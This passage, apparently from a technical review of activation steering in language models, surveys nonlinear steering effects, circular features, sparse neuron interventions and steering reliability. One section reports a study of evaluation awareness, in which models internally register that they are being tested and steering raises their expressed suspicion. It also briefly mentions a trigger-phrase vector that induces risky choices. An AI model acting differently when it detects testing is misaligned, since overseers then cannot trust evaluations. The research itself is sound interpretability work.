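In the Eiffel Tower replication, the steering strength that made the model mention the tower in its business ideas also made its answer about itself break down.

The trait experiments test the explanation directly because they hold coherence fixed. At one layer, a varying strength gave consistently higher trait scores than a constant one. GPT-6 Astra's edit against looping gives similar evidence. The edit worked better when Wang and colleagues kept its direction and trained only the part that sets the strength.

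The direction still mattered, as Wang and colleagues found that building it from short synthetic texts, as Astra had done, was substantially more effective than using Qwen's own answers. Qwen's looping answers may also differ from its other answers in subject or difficulty, which would add irrelevant components to the direction.

However, in the trait experiments, constant strengths did about as well as varying ones when each layer had its own vector. A constant vector can also have different effects in different contexts because of how the model processes it, as with the vector that made Gemma 3 choose risky options only after a trigger phrase. The explanation therefore has good support for single-layer steering, but it does not apply to all constant vectors.

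### When the network does not treat directions linearly

The explanations so far assume that adding more of a direction gives more of the same effect. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, gives two counterexamples in ordinary language models, one to each of the two claims Olah had reduced the hypothesis to.

Olah claims that a longer vector represents a stronger feature. Hewitt trained a single vector v together with four strengths, α₁ to α₄. Adding α₁v steered the model for one task only, and each of the other strengths steered it for a different task. One of the tasks was to write with negative sentiment. Changing the vector's length therefore changed which behaviour appeared.

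The other claim is that the sum of two vectors represents the features of both. Hewitt trained two vectors that each steered well for their own task, but their sum steered for a third, unrelated task.

A few simple units are enough to produce both effects. Let x and y be an activation's components along two directions, and let three tasks depend on the following quantities, where max(0, z) means z if it is positive and zero otherwise:

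- task A: max(0, x − y − 2)
- task B: max(0, y − x − 2)
- task C: max(0, x + y − 5)

Adding (3, 0) to an activation of zero gives A a value of 1 and leaves the others at zero. Adding (0, 3) does the same for B. Adding both gives (3, 3), which turns A and B off and gives C a value of 1.

A single direction can control several tasks in a similar way. For a strength a, the expression

max(0, a − 2) − 2 max(0, a − 3) + max(0, a − 4)

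equals 1 when a = 3 and zero when a is at most 2 or at least 4. Shifted copies of it could respond at 6, 9 and 12, so that each strength starts a different task. The MLP layers of a transformer contain thousands of nonlinear units that could combine like this, although Hewitt's vectors may work by another mechanism.

One objection is that these vectors are unnatural, because Hewitt found them by gradient descent, which searches for any vector that meets an objective. A difference-in-means vector or an SAE dictionary entry comes from the model's activations on ordinary text, so it might be a better guide to the model's own features.

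Hewitt sees no reason to call those vectors more natural, because an average of activations in a space with thousands of dimensions is also an odd object, and it is unclear what should count as a basic feature. Hewitt adds that trained vectors steer better, with less damage to the text and fewer unwanted effects. Hewitt accepts that a precise definition of "natural" may exist, but says anyone who thinks the distinction is important should provide one and show that it excludes the counterexamples.

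Good performance only partly answers the objection. It does not show that a vector is one of the model's features, because the vector can steer well through a pathway the model does not normally use, as in the interpretability illusion described earlier. But the objection also applies to ordinary methods once researchers increase the steering strength. For example, the function vectors that worked in Qwen and Llama were far longer than a typical natural change.

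Hewitt also says that the experiments leave room for some directions to be truly linear. They contradict the idea that researchers can rely on linearity for any feature, but not the weak hypothesis that some features are directions. The experiments also don't show that nonlinearity caused the failures in the six cases. A few results are consistent with nonlinearity, but also with other explanations. A tennis entry changed a model's favourite sport to soccer at one strength and to tennis at twice that strength, and the effect of a vector for malicious code shifted from suppressing dissent to hacking as its strength rose.

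### Circular features

Some features need more than one direction because of their structure. Engels and colleagues (2025) found that language models can arrange the days of the week or the months of the year in a circle, which takes two dimensions.

As a simple example, the four seasons can be placed on a circle, with spring at (1, 0), summer at (0, 1), autumn at (−1, 0) and winter at (0, −1). Moving from spring to summer means adding (−1, 1). Adding the same vector to autumn gives (−2, 1), which is still closer to autumn than to winter. No fixed vector can turn every season into the next one, because that change is a rotation.

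A single direction can still do part of the task. A large push along (0, 1) moves every season towards summer, and a dot product with (0, 1) is highest for summer. Hewitt regards these circles as a milder exception than the trained vectors because researchers can still read each value linearly. In the discussion of Smith's 2024 post *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong*, one commenter goes further, citing the circles as evidence that one-dimensional features are an incomplete account.

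Steering a behaviour with a fixed result, such as answering in French, differs from steering one where the change depends on the starting point, such as moving every date forward by one day. Circular features show a limit of single directions, but they don't explain the results in the table because none of the six cases tested the second kind of behaviour.

### Behaviour spread across layers

A model may also produce a behaviour through many small contributions at different layers, and one vector at one layer might not replace them. In *Distributed Sparse Interventions in Language Models*, Ernst, Linhardt and colleagues (2026) developed a method that makes small changes throughout the network. They use "neuron" to mean an individual number in an attention head's output, before the model writes that output to the residual stream.

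The method finds a small set of neurons for each task in four steps:

1. It measures how each neuron's average value differs between prompts with ten worked examples and prompts with none.
2. It uses gradients to estimate how much adding that difference would help the model to give the correct answer.
3. It selects the neurons with the largest estimated benefit.
4. It repeats the estimate with the current changes in place, adjusting the selection and the strength of each neuron for up to 50 rounds.

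The last step allows for nonlinear effects. When Ernst and colleagues changed single neurons in Llama 3.2 3B during translation from English to French, the effect was not proportional to the strength of the change. Changing some of the 16 neurons that looked most helpful made the correct word less likely. Pairs of neurons in different layers also interacted, and the best result needed a different strength for each. These changes were multiples of differences that occur naturally between prompts, so they are less open than Hewitt's vectors to the objection that they are artificial.

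The researchers tested 12 tasks in three models. The prompt contained the answer in six tasks, such as picking the fruit from a list, but not in the other six, such as naming a country's capital. The table gives average accuracy on prompts without worked examples for the two models where they could also test function vectors.

| Intervention | Llama, answer in prompt | Llama, answer not in prompt | Qwen3 8B, answer in prompt | Qwen3 8B, answer not in prompt |
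|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28% | 2% | 3% | 4% |
| Function vector at its best layer | 63% | 57% | 43% | 33% |
| 64 neurons without the last step | 73% | 66% | 65% | 53% |
| 64 neurons with all four steps | 98% | 89% | 98% | 87% |

The 64 neurons were less than 0.1% of those in the attention heads, and changing them often worked as well as giving the model ten examples. In Qwen, between 4 and 32 neurons were enough for many of the tasks.

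These results do not show that the tasks need changes at several layers. When Ernst and colleagues restricted the method to a single layer, a third of the way through the network, that layer could be enough with 64 or more neurons, though spreading the changes across layers was clearly better with fewer. In Llama and Qwen, the matrix that writes the attention heads' outputs to the residual stream is linear, so fixed changes to the heads of one layer add up to one fixed vector in the stream. Success at one layer therefore means that a single direction was enough. The function vectors probably did worse because researchers build them by averaging the outputs of heads that help with many tasks, whereas the new method optimised its changes for each task.

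A comparison with stronger dense vectors supports this reading. On the AxBench concepts, where the alternatives include trained directions, the new method performed about as well as recent dense methods. In Gemma 2 9B, Ernst and colleagues examined 150 concepts that they had steered successfully by changing a set of 256 neurons for each concept. Although the concepts ranged from grammar to subject matter, 81 neurons each appeared in more than 80% of the sets. Most of the neurons in the sets were in the later part of the network, so different concepts may affect the text through a shared mechanism.

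Neurons in the MLP layers can also steer a model. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) selected neurons in open models by what activates them and what they contribute to the output. Steering with the neurons' output vectors worked about as well as trained methods and required no labelled examples or trained dictionary.

The companion article suggests why a vector from one place can be enough. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers, and that a neuron adds two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% of cases or fewer. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B adds "John" both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for John the Evangelist. An automatic description of when the neuron is active does not include the name. The neuron's output is consistent even though the contexts are unrelated,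 and the output matters more than the context for steering.

Other behaviours seem to involve many neurons. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) report in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that about 100 MLP neurons are enough to control whether a verb agrees with its subject. But steering a behaviour can take far fewer directions than the number of neurons that normally produce it, because many neurons can write along the same direction.

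The best direct evidence that a trait can be spread across layers comes from the trait experiments, in which constant vectors at every layer scored far higher than a similar vector at one layer. But this may be because several small changes damage the text less than one large change with the same total effect, whether or not the trait is spread across layers.

### Reading a representation and controlling behaviour

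A direction that detects a property well may still control it poorly. In AxBench, choosing SAE entries that detected concepts better did not improve steering. Conversely, Shone and Dunlap found that neurons usually detected harmful text less well than trained classifiers did, but steered about as well as trained methods.

In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) measured detection, expression and control for the same property, whether a model is being tested. They studied six open models with 7 to 49 billion parameters. To find a direction, they used 16 pairs of prompts. Both prompts in a pair gave the same task, but one presented the user as a real person and the other as an AI evaluator.

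They first used the direction to distinguish questions in an honesty test from messages that real users had sent to a chatbot. At the best layer, every model scored above 0.7, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The real messages also differed from the test questions in subject and length, which may have made the two easier to tell apart.

Few of the models' answers expressed suspicion of a test. A judge model rated 3,000 answers from each model on a scale from 0 for no sign of suspicion to 3 for changing strategy because of it. At least 93.9% of each model's answers scored zero. The ratings correlated only weakly with the internal signal. The highest correlation was 0.188, in Qwen3-32B, compared with 0.134 for the best random direction. In four of the six models, random directions correlated more strongly with the ratings than the real one did.

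The correlation is weak partly because the suspicion was rare. In Qwen3-32B, 5.27% of answers scored above zero. Even a detector that ranked all of those answers above the rest would have a rank correlation of only about 0.39 with the ratings, so 0.188 is nearly half the maximum. But the random direction reached about a third of it, so there is little evidence that the internal signal predicts what a model says.

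Steering along the same direction nevertheless made three of the four models express more suspicion. The average rating rose by up to 1.5 points in Qwen3-8B, 0.7 in Olmo3-7B and 0.2 in Olmo3-32B. An increase of 1.5 could mean that every answer contained a hint of suspicion or that half of them received the highest rating. In Qwen3-32B the effect was irregular, and many settings produced empty answers. Some disturbance was likely because the added vector could be as long as an average activation, about twice the relative strength that worked best in the Eiffel Tower replication.

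The direction had some control over suspicion even though it barely predicted when the model would express suspicion, so this is not an example of a readable property that steering cannot control. A model may represent that it is in a test when nothing calls for mentioning it, and strong enough steering may make it say so anyway.

Different training stages of Olmo3-7B give better evidence that control depends on more than the direction. Heidari and colleagues compared the base model with versions saved after three later stages of training. The direction was almost the same in all three later versions, with cosine similarities of at least 0.998, but the largest effect of steering grew from stage to stage, so training must have changed how the rest of the model responded. In the larger Olmo3 model, the effect did not grow steadily, and the base version responded most strongly.

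### What predicts unreliable steering

Researchers can partly predict how reliably a steering vector will work from the examples they use to build it. In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2025) tested this with Llama 2 7B Chat and 36 sets of two-choice questions about an assistant's behaviour and personality. Braun measured how far steering moved the model's preference towards the answer that showed the behaviour, and how often it moved the preference the wrong way.

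One predictor of how reliably steering works is how closely the difference within each pair of examples matches the direction of the average difference, which is the steering vector. If two pairs differ by (3, 1) and (3, −1), the average is (3, 0), and each difference has a cosine similarity of 0.95 with it. If they differ by (1, 3) and (1, −3), the average is (1, 0) and the similarity is 0.32. Steering was more reliable for behaviours with higher similarity.

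The other predictor is how well the direction separates activations with the behaviour from those without it. Braun measured this as

d′ = |m₁ − m₂| / √((s₁² + s₂²) / 2)

where m₁ and m₂ are the average components of the two groups along the direction, and s₁ and s₂ are their standard deviations. If the averages are 2 and 6 and both standard deviations are 1, d′ is 4 and the groups barely overlap. If the standard deviations are 4, d′ is 1 and the overlap is large. Steering was more reliable when d′ was high.

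Braun concludes that steering becomes unreliable when a straight line poorly approximates how the model represents the behaviour. The predictors fit that explanation, but they would also fit a label that covers two behaviours. Suppose half of the pairs show praise and differ by (3, 0), while the other half show agreement and differ by (0, 3). The average difference is (1.5, 1.5), and every pair has a cosine similarity of 0.71 with it, even though both behaviours are perfectly linear. Low similarity therefore suggests that one direction may not be enough, but it doesn't show why.

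Changing how researchers build the vector may not help much. Braun compared seven types of prompt and found that they produced vectors that pointed in different directions but performed similarly overall. Behaviours that were hard to steer with one type tended to be hard to steer with the others.

Tan and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024). How well steering worked depended mostly on the set of questions, and similar sets were steerable in two different models. They also found that a vector transferred better to new prompts when the unsteered model already behaved similarly on the old and new prompts. This is a problem for reproducing a full behaviour, because steering is usually meant to make a model do something it does not normally do.
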